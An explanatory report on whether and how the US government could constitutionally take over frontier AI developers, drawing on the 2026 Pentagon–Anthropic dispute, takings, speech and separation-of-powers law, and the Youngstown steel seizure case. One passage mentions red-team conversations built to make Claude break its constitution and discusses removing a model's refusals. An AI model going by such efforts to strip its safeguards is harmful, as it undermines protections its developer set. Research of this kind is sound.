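# Constitutional limits on a US government takeover of AI companies

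## What a federal takeover would consist of

A federal takeover of an AI company is any act that gives the United States government ownership, possession or operating control of the company or its models. This report concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The government has never taken one over. The prospect became less remote in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use a Korean War production law to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its model, Claude (*The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat*, Bloomberg Law, 2026).

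A federal takeover is usually called "nationalization", which suggests a single event in which the state takes ownership of a company. *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay, called a consolidated government project unlikely on legal, political and practical grounds, and expected Washington to gain influence over the labs through many separate policies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, also places formal seizure at the extreme end of a range of controls over who holds a model, who may use it and who decides on its release. These political forecasts don't settle the legal question, because the Constitution treats copying a file, seizing an office and buying a share differently.

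### What there is to take

The obvious target is the files that hold a model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and make the model behave as it does. Claude and its rivals are large language models, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes as algorithmic systems that learn patterns in language from massive datasets and then generate responses or take actions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. If the weights are copied, the developer keeps its own copy and can go on selling access, but it loses exclusivity.

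A copy of the weights also carries some of the developer's choices. The court's order describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Training shapes how the model responds, separate software monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy commits customers to avoid certain uses. Someone who copies the weights escapes the software and the contract but keeps the effects of training, including any tendency to decline particular requests. On the version Anthropic built for national security agencies, the monitoring software could not intervene, and the court found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

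With the weights alone, a government could run today's model, but to build the next one it would also want the training code, the datasets and the records of what worked. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, argues that these transfer less easily than hardware, because another lab can use new chips at once but may struggle to adopt a technique that depends on someone else's model design.

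The computers an AI company uses often belong to someone else. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a public share sale showed $637 billion of computing commitments, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) cites a figure of $417 billion from the same filing for future leases of computing and infrastructure. A government that seized such a company would become a tenant. SpaceX, one of the companies that supplies Anthropic with computing, expects up to $120.5 billion from it through 2029, but either party can cancel that deal on 90 days' notice. To be sure of keeping the computers, the government would also have to deal with their owners, who would have their own claims to payment.

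Customer contracts are valuable only while the customers stay. Fried notes that many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage, without multiyear commitments, and that nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft operate. All three companies also invest in, supply and compete with Anthropic.

The government could reach everything a company owns at once by acquiring its shares, but the shares with economic value may not be the ones with voting control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for its share sale, describes two special classes of stock that have no economic rights. One lets a trust elect a majority of the board. The other gives 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally to a company owned by the co-founders.

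The government cannot seize a lab's employees. jhallard argues that much of what keeps a lab at the frontier is tacit knowledge held by a few researchers, many of them already rich, who can change employers freely because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. In the takeover jhallard imagines, a few senior people resign, the rest work less hard, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. This is one insider's judgment, based on an invented scenario, but Meta's experience gives it some support. Meta hired leading researchers away from rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars and, according to the essay, had still not caught up by early 2026. jhallard also concedes that the argument may stop holding, because every frontier lab is trying to automate its research, and a lab that needs fewer irreplaceable people is easier to take over.

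### Six measures

An invented company makes the differences easier to see. It is a private AI developer with 4,000 employees and rented data centers, and it refuses to give the military a model without usage limits. Investors last valued it at $500 billion, less than the 2026 valuations of $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI reported in WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*.

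The most direct action the government could take is to seize the business and run it. Federal officers would take possession of the offices, accounts and systems and appoint someone to manage the company, though legal ownership might stay with the shareholders throughout. The government would then hold the model weights, the code and the company's place in its leases and contracts, but it would keep the 4,000 employees only as long as they chose to stay.

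The government could instead leave the business alone and requisition the weights, either by demanding a copy or by making one. This would disrupt the company least and is probably the quickest way to get a working model. But the copy would lose value quickly. jhallard expects a model obtained under compulsion to fall behind the best commercial models within a quarter. The copy would also still refuse the requests it was trained to refuse.

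An official who wanted newer or different models would do better to order the company to supply or alter one. The mildest version is a priority order, which a company must accept and fill ahead of its other customers' orders. The example company already sells models, so an order to supply one without usage limits would remove a term of sale, but an order to retrain the model until it stops refusing certain requests would require engineers to make a product that does not exist yet. In jhallard's scenario, the company objects to retraining because nobody fully understands how a model's trained restraint relates to its ability, so the government cannot properly specify what it is ordering.

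The government could gain control of a company by taking enough shares to replace its board. How many it needs depends on the company's share structure. The example company's shares are worth $500 billion in total at the last price, so if it has a single class of voting stock, a controlling 51% would come to $255 billion. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, raises the possibility of taking only the controlling shares of a company structured like Anthropic and paying well below the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hoped to go public. Porcaro admits that this tactic would be fairly novel and that a court might be skeptical. Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that even Senator Bernie Sanders's simpler plan to take 50% of AI firms' stock violates the Fifth Amendment.

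The government can also gain control by agreement. The company sells it stock, or grants it board seats or a veto, in return for money, contracts or regulatory relief. The government has made such deals before, and had equity stakes in 40 companies by November 2026, according to Klaassen (2026) in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*. An owner who consents has little basis for claiming that the government took its property. The case is harder when officials obtained that consent by threatening something worse.

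Excluding a company from federal business puts pressure on it but is not a takeover, because the government does not gain anything it can run. Officials stop buying from the company and may tell their contractors to stop as well. In February and March 2026, the government ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, barred defense contractors from any dealings with the company, and designated it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in August that these measures were unlawful, though nobody in the case disputed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor. The contractor ban was the most dangerous measure for Anthropic, because the cloud companies that rent it computers and resell its models are also federal contractors.

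Lighter controls, such as a duty to report safety tests or to let officials examine a model before release, fall short of a takeover because they leave the developer in charge. The distinction is less clear when officials decide what the developer may release. In June 2026 the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, and The Cairo Review observes that the episode left it unclear who had authority to make such a decision.

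### The constitutional texts

A takeover can be unlawful because no statute authorizes it or because it violates a constitutional limit. Congress can fix the first problem by enacting a statute, which both houses must pass and the president must sign, unless two-thirds of each house vote to override a veto. The second problem requires a constitutional amendment, ratified by three-quarters of the states, because constitutional limits bind Congress too.

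The Constitution contains no clause on nationalizing companies (official text, World Intellectual Property Organization database of national laws). The relevant rules are scattered, and most are short.

Article I gives Congress the power to make laws, including laws that regulate interstate commerce and support the armed forces. It also lets the government spend Treasury money only under "Appropriations made by Law", so buying a company for $500 billion would require an appropriation that covers the purchase.

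Article II gives the president the executive power, command of the armed forces and a duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". It does not mention any power to take private property.

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts apply it to executive officials as well as Congress. They apply it both to bans on speaking and to some demands that a person speak.

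The Fifth Amendment's due process clause bars the government from depriving anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Due process usually means notice and a chance to answer before the government acts. The takings clause bars the government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation."

The Thirteenth Amendment abolishes slavery and involuntary servitude, except as punishment for a crime. It protects people from forced labor, so it matters to the example company's 4,000 employees but not to its shareholders.

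Articles I and II divide power between Congress and the president, so a seizure that the president could not order alone may become lawful once Congress authorizes it. The takings clause lets the government take property but requires it to pay compensation. The First and Thirteenth Amendments can bar a measure even if Congress has approved it and the government has offered compensation. A takeover would probably combine several measures and draw objections under most of these provisions, but the main objection to each measure would fall under one of them.

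| Measure | Applied to the example company | Clause chiefly engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing and operating the business | Officers run it in place of its managers | Articles I and II: who may order this |
| Copying or requisitioning the weights | The government runs its own copy | Fifth Amendment, takings clause |
| Ordering the company to supply or alter a model | Engineers must deliver a model without limits, or retrain one | First Amendment; Thirteenth if the order binds individual employees |
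| Taking shares | The government votes the stock and replaces the board | Fifth Amendment, takings clause |
| Obtaining control by agreement | The company trades stock or board seats for federal money | Article I: authority to make the deal and spend on it |
| Excluding the company from federal business | Agencies, and perhaps contractors, stop dealing with it | First Amendment; Fifth Amendment, due process clause |

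### Stopping a takeover and being paid for one

A company that wins in court may get either an injunction or compensation. An injunction orders the government to do or stop doing something, such as give back the offices, withdraw the demand or delete the copy. Compensation is money, and it leaves the government's act in place. The Constitution requires just compensation for a taking. Justia's *Just Compensation* quotes the Supreme Court's definition of this as "a full and perfect equivalent for the property taken", which normally means fair market value on the date of the taking. The Court's reason for the rule is that it would be unfair for a few owners to bear alone a cost that belongs to the public as a whole.

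Whether an owner can expect compensation or a court order stopping the takeover depends largely on whether the officials had authority to act. Porcaro says that if a court finds the government properly authorized a seizure of stock, the seizure would probably go through, and the shareholders could only argue about the price. If the officials had no authority, the owner can ask the court to stop them.

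Investors in the example company might be content with $500 billion. The injunction matters more to its managers, who turned down the military over how it would use the model, because money would not resolve that objection. The injunction also has to come before the government copies the weights. A judge can confirm that officers have obeyed an order to leave a building, but if the judge orders the government to delete the weights from its machines, neither the judge nor the company can easily confirm that no copy remains.

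## Four views of how far the government may go

Most arguments about federal control of AI companies concern something smaller than a takeover. In 2026 the subject was usually the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic or Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take half of the largest developers' stock. The principles behind these arguments also apply to a takeover, and they fall into four views. Under the first, the president decides. Under the second, the government needs an act of Congress and must pay the owners in full. Under the third, the public owes the owners little or nothing. Under the fourth, some kinds of control are unlawful regardless of what Congress enacts or how much it pays. The views overlap, and scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, hold two of them.

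### The president decides

In January 2026 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The administration said a supplier had no business setting such limits. In April, after the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) declined to suspend Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that command over military operations lies with the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

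The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in that court. Its main argument is that voters can remove the officials who decide how to fight a war but have no say over a company's chief executive. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, adds that a company that sells itself as indispensable to American power cannot then decide when the country may use its technology in its own defense. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the practical argument that once the military depends on a model, a vendor that can withhold or alter it creates an operational risk, even if the vendor never intends sabotage.

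All of this supports excluding a supplier, which is far less than seizing one. Thayer accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but objects to one that becomes part of military systems and then keeps a veto over lawful operations. The example company has turned the military down from the start, so AFPI's argument gives the government no claim on it. In an earlier essay, *In Claude We Trust?* (2026), Thayer expected the dispute to end with the government using another AI system, just as Palantir took over when Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon drone program. Thayer also wants Congress to settle the surveillance question and to be among the bodies that set the terms of war. The accountability argument is a reason for elected officials to outrank a company, but not for the president to act without Congress.

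The administration's own position narrowed over the year. In February, Hegseth threatened to use Anthropic's software without its consent under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). By June, a presidential memorandum took the milder approach of terminating the program if a vendor imposed unauthorized restrictions, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. In July, a Justice Department lawyer told the trial judge that Hegseth had no legal authority beyond purchasing decisions under the supply chain statute, according to a live account of the hearing by Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

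Some writers go further than the government's lawyers. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, compares frontier AI to nuclear weapons. Gruber (2026) quotes Thompson as writing that if a private company built such weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". This may well be an accurate prediction of what a powerful state will do, but the Constitution exists partly to stop the state from doing everything it has an incentive to do.

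In The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* (May 2023), the labor lawyer Thomas Geoghegan argues that the president's war powers already allow "just enough control" of AI companies to stop them from building something that could rival the state. Under his proposal, the president would issue an order putting nonvoting directors on the boards of OpenAI, DeepMind and their competitors. These directors could read every internal document about AI development, and their risk assessments would go to the president and then to Congress. The order would expire after a year unless security concerns justified renewing it, and Congress could override it at any time.

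Geoghegan has to explain why *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* does not rule out his plan. In that 1952 case, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills without Congress's approval. Geoghegan argues that the steel companies were only making steel, whereas AI companies may be developing a threat to the existence of the state. He also says that his plan takes no property, because it collects intelligence and leaves ownership in private hands.

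Geoghegan's principle is much broader than his remedy. If a threat to the state's existence lets the president act without Congress, it is hard to see why that power would end with observers on a board. Geoghegan also suggests that in a true emergency the president could ignore a Supreme Court ruling, as Lincoln defied Chief Justice Taney in 1861, but courts would not recognize such a power.

### Congress authorizes it and the owners get paid

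The demand for a statute has support across the political spectrum. When reports appeared that Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, Democratic senators Warren and Kim objected in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress passed the act to mobilize industry in emergencies and to protect national security. On the right, Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) grants that Congress gave the Pentagon substantial power over supply chain risks and that this power "deserves serious respect". But the foundation, a technology think tank, sided with Anthropic because Congress also set conditions and procedures for using that power, and officials must follow them.

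Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for Cato, apply the same test to friendlier methods, such as buying stakes in companies. They argue that the Trump administration has bought such stakes without clear government-wide authority from Congress. They also doubt that these deals are voluntary when the government also awards the company's federal contracts, enforces antitrust law against it and approves its data centers.

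This view also holds that the government must pay for what it takes. Somin, a law professor and a colleague of theirs at Cato, holds that confiscating stock is a taking whatever Congress calls it. He worries that if the government may take AI companies because they built on other people's knowledge, it may take almost anything, since houses, refrigerators and his own books on democracy all draw on what earlier generations worked out. If AI companies used copyrighted work illegally, Somin says, the people they wronged should sue for damages, since giving the companies' stock to the government would do nothing for those people.

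Somin also argues that a later president would inherit control of publicly owned AI, though supporters of public ownership tend to imagine officials they like in charge. Somin thinks a government monopoly would make dangerous AI more dangerous by concentrating control in politicians and their allies. Somin would rather restrict particular uses, and says limits may be justified in warfare and surveillance.

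Huddleston and DeHaven expect even a minority stake to create conflicts of interest. A regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that lowers the value of the government's shares, and a purchasing office might favor the company the government partly owns. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejects both outright ownership and the "soft" version, in which the government takes equity or a share of profits. Thierer argues that officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and that competition makes those choices better. Thierer instead proposes broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

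These are reasons for Congress to vote against a takeover, but they would not give a court grounds to strike one down if Congress had authorized it and paid in full. To take over the example company on these terms, Congress would have to pass a statute and find about $500 billion. That is a severe political obstacle, but on this camp's reading of the Constitution, the government could take over the company if it met those terms.

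### The public already has a claim

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Sanders approaches the question of what the public should pay by arguing that developers trained their models on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He draws the principle that "when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth". He points to Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue, and to Norway, whose oil fund is worth more than $2 trillion.

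A weakness of the oil comparison is that Norway and Alaska were largely collecting money from their own property. Norway owns the petroleum under its seabed, and Alaska owns much of the land its oil comes from. But the text that trained Claude or ChatGPT mostly belonged to individual authors and publishers, or to nobody. As Somin objected, the use of that text is a better argument for paying the authors than for giving half of each company to the Treasury.

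Sanders's second argument, which doesn't depend on where the data came from, is that a few billionaires should not control a technology that may reshape everyone's life, and that public shares would carry votes that could block harmful decisions. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that executives who predict their products will wipe out huge numbers of jobs can hardly complain that partial nationalization is unfair to them. It also argues that the case for public ownership of more than half is stronger than most people realize.

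Sanders's bill partly addresses the worry about who would control the votes. A seven-member commission would manage the shares, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office. A hostile president would still nominate its members, but only from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them.

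The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to go much further. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the owners of AI companies hold a weapon of mass destruction and "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". He calls this a question of sovereignty and says that unless the people control such a weapon, its owners will end up controlling them. He names the Defense Production Act as the law the government could use.

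A year earlier, Ackerman was more careful about the law. In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an essay in his newsletter Forever Wars, he conceded that the Supreme Court had stopped Truman's steel seizure and that Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. He proposed instead that when the AI boom collapses and the companies ask for a bailout, the government could set contract rates "just pennies shy of confiscatory". He also suggested that Congress might quietly restore the lapsed power, and that a threat to add justices might persuade the Supreme Court to abandon its steel precedent. He was fairly open that his plan depends on changing the law.

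In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Schneier and Sanders (Nathan Sanders, not the senator) propose a cheaper and less combative route. The government would wait for the companies to fail in the financial markets, then run research and product development as national laboratories under Congress's oversight and operate the computers like a public water or power utility. Executives and investors would get no "golden parachute".

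This version fits the takings clause far better than Ackerman's, because a failed company has little market value to pay for. But it depends on the company having failed, and the government cannot pay a bankrupt company's price for one that investors value as highly as Anthropic. Schneier and Sanders would also cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and let anyone who objects leave. If jhallard is right that a few researchers hold much of what keeps a lab at the frontier, the government would lose a good part of what it had just acquired.

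### Some control is unlawful at any price

The three camps above argue about who may take a company and for how much. Civil liberties groups have raised an objection that compensation would not resolve, in *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). The free speech group FIRE filed the brief in Anthropic's case with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), Cato, a technology industry coalition and an association of First Amendment lawyers.

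Anthropic's developers shape what Claude will say and refuse by choosing its training data and writing the principles it should follow, in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. The groups compare this to editing, and they rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated online platforms' decisions about what to show as protected expression. If that comparison holds, the government cannot order a developer to remove a model's safeguards, just as it cannot order a newspaper to print an article. The brief calls such an order "classic compelled speech". It makes the same claim for Anthropic's usage policy, on the theory that the policy also expresses the company's values.

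Huddleston and DeHaven attribute speech rights to the people who design chatbots, not to the chatbots themselves. They add that users have a right to ask questions and to speak anonymously, which a government might threaten if it had a stake in the company and perhaps access to its data.

A government that wants to remove a model's refusals would probably need someone to retrain the model rather than rely on prompts to get around them. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, cites independent researchers who put Claude Sonnet 4.6 through long automated conversations designed to make it violate its constitution. It did so only 2% of the time. The compelled speech argument is strongest when the government orders the developer to do the retraining.

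The free-speech argument applies less well when the government takes something without telling the developer to say anything. FIRE and its allies objected to the demand that Anthropic change its product and to the punishment that followed its refusal. They did not address a government that copies the weights and leaves the company alone. A speech interest also does not rule out all regulation. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the lawsuits that AI laws might provoke, treats the First Amendment as a serious litigation risk for limits on developing or releasing models, but concludes that lawmakers can regulate effectively if they draft carefully. The risk is greater when officials try to write a model's values. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argue that rules about the contents of documents like Claude's constitution run into the First Amendment.

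Far fewer people make the matching argument about labor, that the government cannot force a company's researchers to work for it. FIRE's brief does not make it, and no party to the Anthropic cases appears to either. The closest thing in the AI debate is jhallard's practical remark that researchers "can't be compelled to stay, or be compelled to try their best", but jhallard disclaims any legal analysis and assumes that a determined government could change the law.

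During a long government shutdown, about 400,000 federal employees had to work without pay, and one lawsuit called this involuntary servitude, which the Thirteenth Amendment forbids. In *Forced to Work Without Pay*, Zatz thought the shutdown raised some new questions but acknowledged that many legal commentators were understandably skeptical of the claim. If the argument is doubtful even for people forced to work without pay, highly paid AI researchers can't assume it will protect them, at least while they remain free to resign.

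### Where the camps part

How far the government may go depends largely on what Congress has already authorized. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, read the Defense Production Act as letting the government force a company to accept contracts for products it doesn't ordinarily make. According to an analysis in Lawfare, it is doubtful that the text supports this broad reading. If the agencies are right, the Act may already authorize an order to retrain a model.

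Even when a statute is clear, people can disagree about how much judges should defer to the executive on national security. O'Neill notes that in April the D.C. Circuit took into account that the case involved "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". In March, nearly 150 former judges had told the same court that it should not defer simply because the executive invokes national security (Foretek 2026, *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference*). Ackerman, on the left, also counts on deference, because courts were reluctant to intervene in security cases during the War on Terror. Thayer, on the government's side, accepts that invoking national security cannot end judicial review.

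The camps also disagree about what counts as a taking and how much the government should pay for one. Geoghegan would let federal appointees read everything in a developer's files and says this takes no property. By contrast, when California required developers to publish general information about their training data, Elon Musk's company xAI argued that the rule took its trade secrets without compensation. Lawfare reports that a federal court refused to block the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that the disclosures threatened any secret, and that xAI appealed. Somin would have the government pay in full, Ackerman would have it pay nothing, and Schneier and Sanders would wait for the market to bring the price down.

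Whether the government may seize model weights depends partly on whether they are speech. A developer's choices in training may be expression even if the resulting file is purely functional. A court that accepted that distinction could forbid an order to retrain Claude and still allow the government to copy it. If the weights themselves are protected, the government needs a First Amendment justification for copying them and must also pay compensation.

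The remaining dispute is whether the government could stop the staff from quitting. An order to the example company would leave its employees free to resign. To keep them, the government would have to forbid individuals to quit, and the Pentagon is not known to have threatened that kind of order in 2026.

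## Whether the president could seize an AI company without Congress

To seize the example company without Congress, a president would have to find the power in Article II, which does not mention taking private property. Government lawyers have sometimes called such a power "inherent", meaning that it follows from the office itself, from command of the armed forces and from the duty to see that the laws are carried out. President Truman's lawyers made that argument in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) and lost. The Supreme Court's decision is still the leading authority on what a president may do without Congress. The facts are fairly close to a fight over AI, because the military said it could not do without a product and the companies that made it would not accept the government's terms.

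### The steel seizure

In late 1951 the steel companies and the United Steelworkers union could not agree on a new contract, and the union gave notice of a strike. American troops were fighting in Korea, in a war Congress never declared. Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend terms but not impose them, and the union kept its members at work in the meantime. In March 1952 the union accepted the board's terms, but the companies rejected them. The companies wanted a large price increase, which Truman believed would wreck the government's price controls. The union then called a nationwide strike to start at 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

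A few hours before the deadline, Truman signed Executive Order 10340, which directed Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Daily management hardly changed. Sawyer made each company's president the operating manager for the United States. These managers kept collecting and spending money in their companies' names and could still pay dividends. But Sawyer could now set wages and working conditions, and the order would last until he decided that the government no longer needed the mills. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again on April 21 to say that Congress could reject it, but Congress took no action.

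The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On April 30 a federal district judge issued an injunction against the seizure, and an appeals court suspended the injunction the same day. On May 3 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. It heard argument on May 12 and 13 and ruled against Truman on June 2 by six votes to three.

Fifty-five days from seizure to final judgment is very fast for a constitutional case, but the government held the mills the whole time because the injunction was suspended. The same timetable would be too slow for an AI company, since government officers at the example company would have almost eight weeks to copy the model weights.

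The government also argued that the judge did not need to step in, since the companies could sue for money later. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, answered that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover money for a seizure that officials had no authority to make, and that the damage from running somebody else's business would be hard to measure. Both points would help an AI company seeking an injunction.

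### Why Truman lost

Black reasoned that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions, and it dismissed the procedure in one of the statutes, the Defense Production Act, as too cumbersome for the crisis.

Without a statute to rely on, the government turned to the president's constitutional powers. It cited cases upholding military commanders' broad powers in a theater of war. Black replied that even if "theater of war" is an expanding idea, command of the armed forces does not include taking private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production. He also rejected the argument from the president's duty to execute the laws, because Truman was carrying out his own policy rather than one Congress had chosen. Truman's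 order stated that policy, gave reasons for it and authorized an official to write rules under it, much as a statute would. Black gave no weight to earlier presidents' seizures, writing that even if they had acted without Congress, Congress had not lost its power to make the laws.

Justice William Douglas added that a seizure is a taking the government must pay for, and that only Congress can raise the money. He concluded that only Congress can authorize a seizure or make one lawful afterward. The argument has some force against a president who seizes the example company, since no president has $500 billion to spend freely.

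Later courts have relied most on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general. Jackson thought that the president's power rises and falls with what Congress has done, and sorted cases into three categories:

1. Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The president then has all the powers of the office plus everything Congress can delegate. If the act is still unconstitutional, that usually means the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
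2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president must rely on independent powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where Congress and the president may share authority. Jackson expected the outcome here to depend more on events than on abstract theory.
3. The act goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress. The president keeps only the powers of the office minus whatever power Congress has over the subject. A court can uphold the act only by ruling that Congress cannot control the matter at all.

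The government had conceded that no statute authorized the steel seizure, so Jackson had to decide whether Congress had been silent on the subject. He found three statutes that addressed it. One let the president seize a plant that failed to fill a compulsory government order. Another let the government condemn property, which means taking it through a legal proceeding and paying for it. The third, the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, set up a procedure for strikes that endangered the country. None of these laws expressly barred the president from seizing a steel mill, but Jackson still put the seizure in the lowest category because Truman had used a method other than those Congress provided.

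Jackson also rejected the government's argument that because the president had sent troops to Korea, the president could seize what those troops needed. Jackson could think of no doctrine "more sinister and alarming" than one that let presidents enlarge their power at home by committing forces abroad. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and support armies. Even in wartime, the Third Amendment lets the military quarter soldiers in private houses only as a law prescribes.

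Justice Felix Frankfurter reviewed the legislative record and found that Congress had authorized seizures of industrial property at least 16 times since 1916, always with limits such as a time period, a defined emergency or a prior refusal by the owner. In 1947, while writing the Taft-Hartley Act, Congress considered giving the president a general power to seize plants in a national emergency, but the House voted the idea down by more than three to one. Frankfurter treated this as equivalent to a written prohibition on seizing an industry without first asking Congress for the power.

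Justice Tom Clark reached the same result on different grounds and did not join Black's opinion. He relied on *Little v. Barreme*, an 1804 case. Congress had authorized the navy to seize American vessels sailing to French ports, but the president's instructions also covered vessels coming from them. The Court held that those instructions could not make the extra seizures lawful. Clark concluded from the case that when Congress has laid down a procedure for the crisis at hand, the president must follow it.

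### The case for Truman

Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote a long dissent, which Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton joined. It states the argument for inherent presidential power better than any other Supreme Court opinion, and a government that seized an AI company would probably rely heavily on it.

Vinson began with undisputed facts. The armed forces had suffered more than 108,000 casualties in Korea. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett swore that a stoppage would immediately cut weapons production, and that American forces were relying on ammunition rather than soldiers' lives to hold the line. Military products used 84% of the national output of certain alloy steels. Vinson wrote that if the president had any power to act in a crisis without a specific statute, nobody could criticize its use here.

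Vinson's dissent argued that Truman was carrying out laws Congress had already passed. Congress had drafted soldiers, appropriated $130 billion for defense and military aid since the Korean War began, and passed price controls. A strike would have defeated the arms program, and granting the companies a price increase to avert it would have defeated the price controls. Vinson therefore saw the seizure as a way to keep those laws working until Congress could decide what to do. The owners would be compensated, and Congress could end the seizure at any time. He accused the majority of a "messenger-boy concept" of the presidency, in which the president may respond to a disaster only by writing to Congress.

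Vinson also cited earlier presidential seizures. Lincoln seized the rail and telegraph lines into Washington without a statute, and when Congress later passed one, its sponsors said that it only confirmed a power he already had. In June 1941, six months before Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt seized an aircraft plant in Inglewood, California, that had been shut down by a strike. Attorney General Robert Jackson strongly defended that seizure, and Vinson quoted him at length.

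Jackson answered that the Inglewood company was under contract to supply the government, that its owners had all but consented, and that in any case a judge should not be bound by what he once said as an advocate. Frankfurter's answer to the wider history of seizures was more damaging. He counted 12 seizures by Roosevelt before Congress passed a wartime seizure law in June 1943. Three had support in existing statutes, and six came after Congress declared war. The remaining three all took place between June and December 1941. Frankfurter accepted that a long, unbroken practice that Congress knows about can become a "gloss" on the president's constitutional power, but he concluded that three seizures in six months did not amount to such a practice.

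The emergency was real, but it did not force Truman to act without Congress's authority, which also weakens Vinson's argument from urgency. Clark noted that during the First World War the government served a compulsory order on a Pennsylvania manufacturer under a statute and seized its plant the same day. Truman had a similar statute available and never explained why he could not use it.

### What the decision left open

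Five justices, including Black, signed the opinion of the Court, which reads as if no emergency could ever give the president power to seize a business. But most of the nine justices were less absolute. Clark wrote that the Constitution gives the president "extensive authority in times of grave and imperative national emergency", and that without instructions from Congress, the extent of that authority depends on how grave the situation is. Clark and the three dissenters made four votes for some emergency power beyond the statutes.

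Two more justices left open whether a president could seize property in other circumstances. Justice Harold Burton said that the strike was not comparable to an imminent invasion or a threatened attack, and that the Court did not face the question of what a president could do in such an emergency. Frankfurter did not decide what a president could do if Congress had passed no relevant law, or if a seizure was brief and would end automatically unless Congress approved it. He also noted that the government had not relied on the powers that come with a declared war. Even Douglas treated wartime seizures connected with military operations as a separate category.

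*Youngstown* establishes that a president cannot seize a company without a statute when Congress has already dealt with the problem and chosen other methods. It does not rule out every seizure without a statute. Clark's opinion is probably the best support for Thomas Geoghegan's view that AI companies are different because they may threaten the existence of the state. But Clark voted against Truman, and would first have asked whether Congress had prescribed a procedure.

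### When silence counts as approval

The case most useful to a later president is the Supreme Court's *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). After Iranians took American diplomats hostage in 1979, President Carter froze Iran's assets in the United States. Dames & Moore, an American firm, sued Iran's atomic energy agency for about $3.4 million it said it was owed for studying possible nuclear plant sites. A court attached Iranian bank property to secure the claim. Under the deal that freed the hostages, the United States agreed to cancel such attachments and move the claims to an international tribunal. The firm argued that the president had no power to do either.

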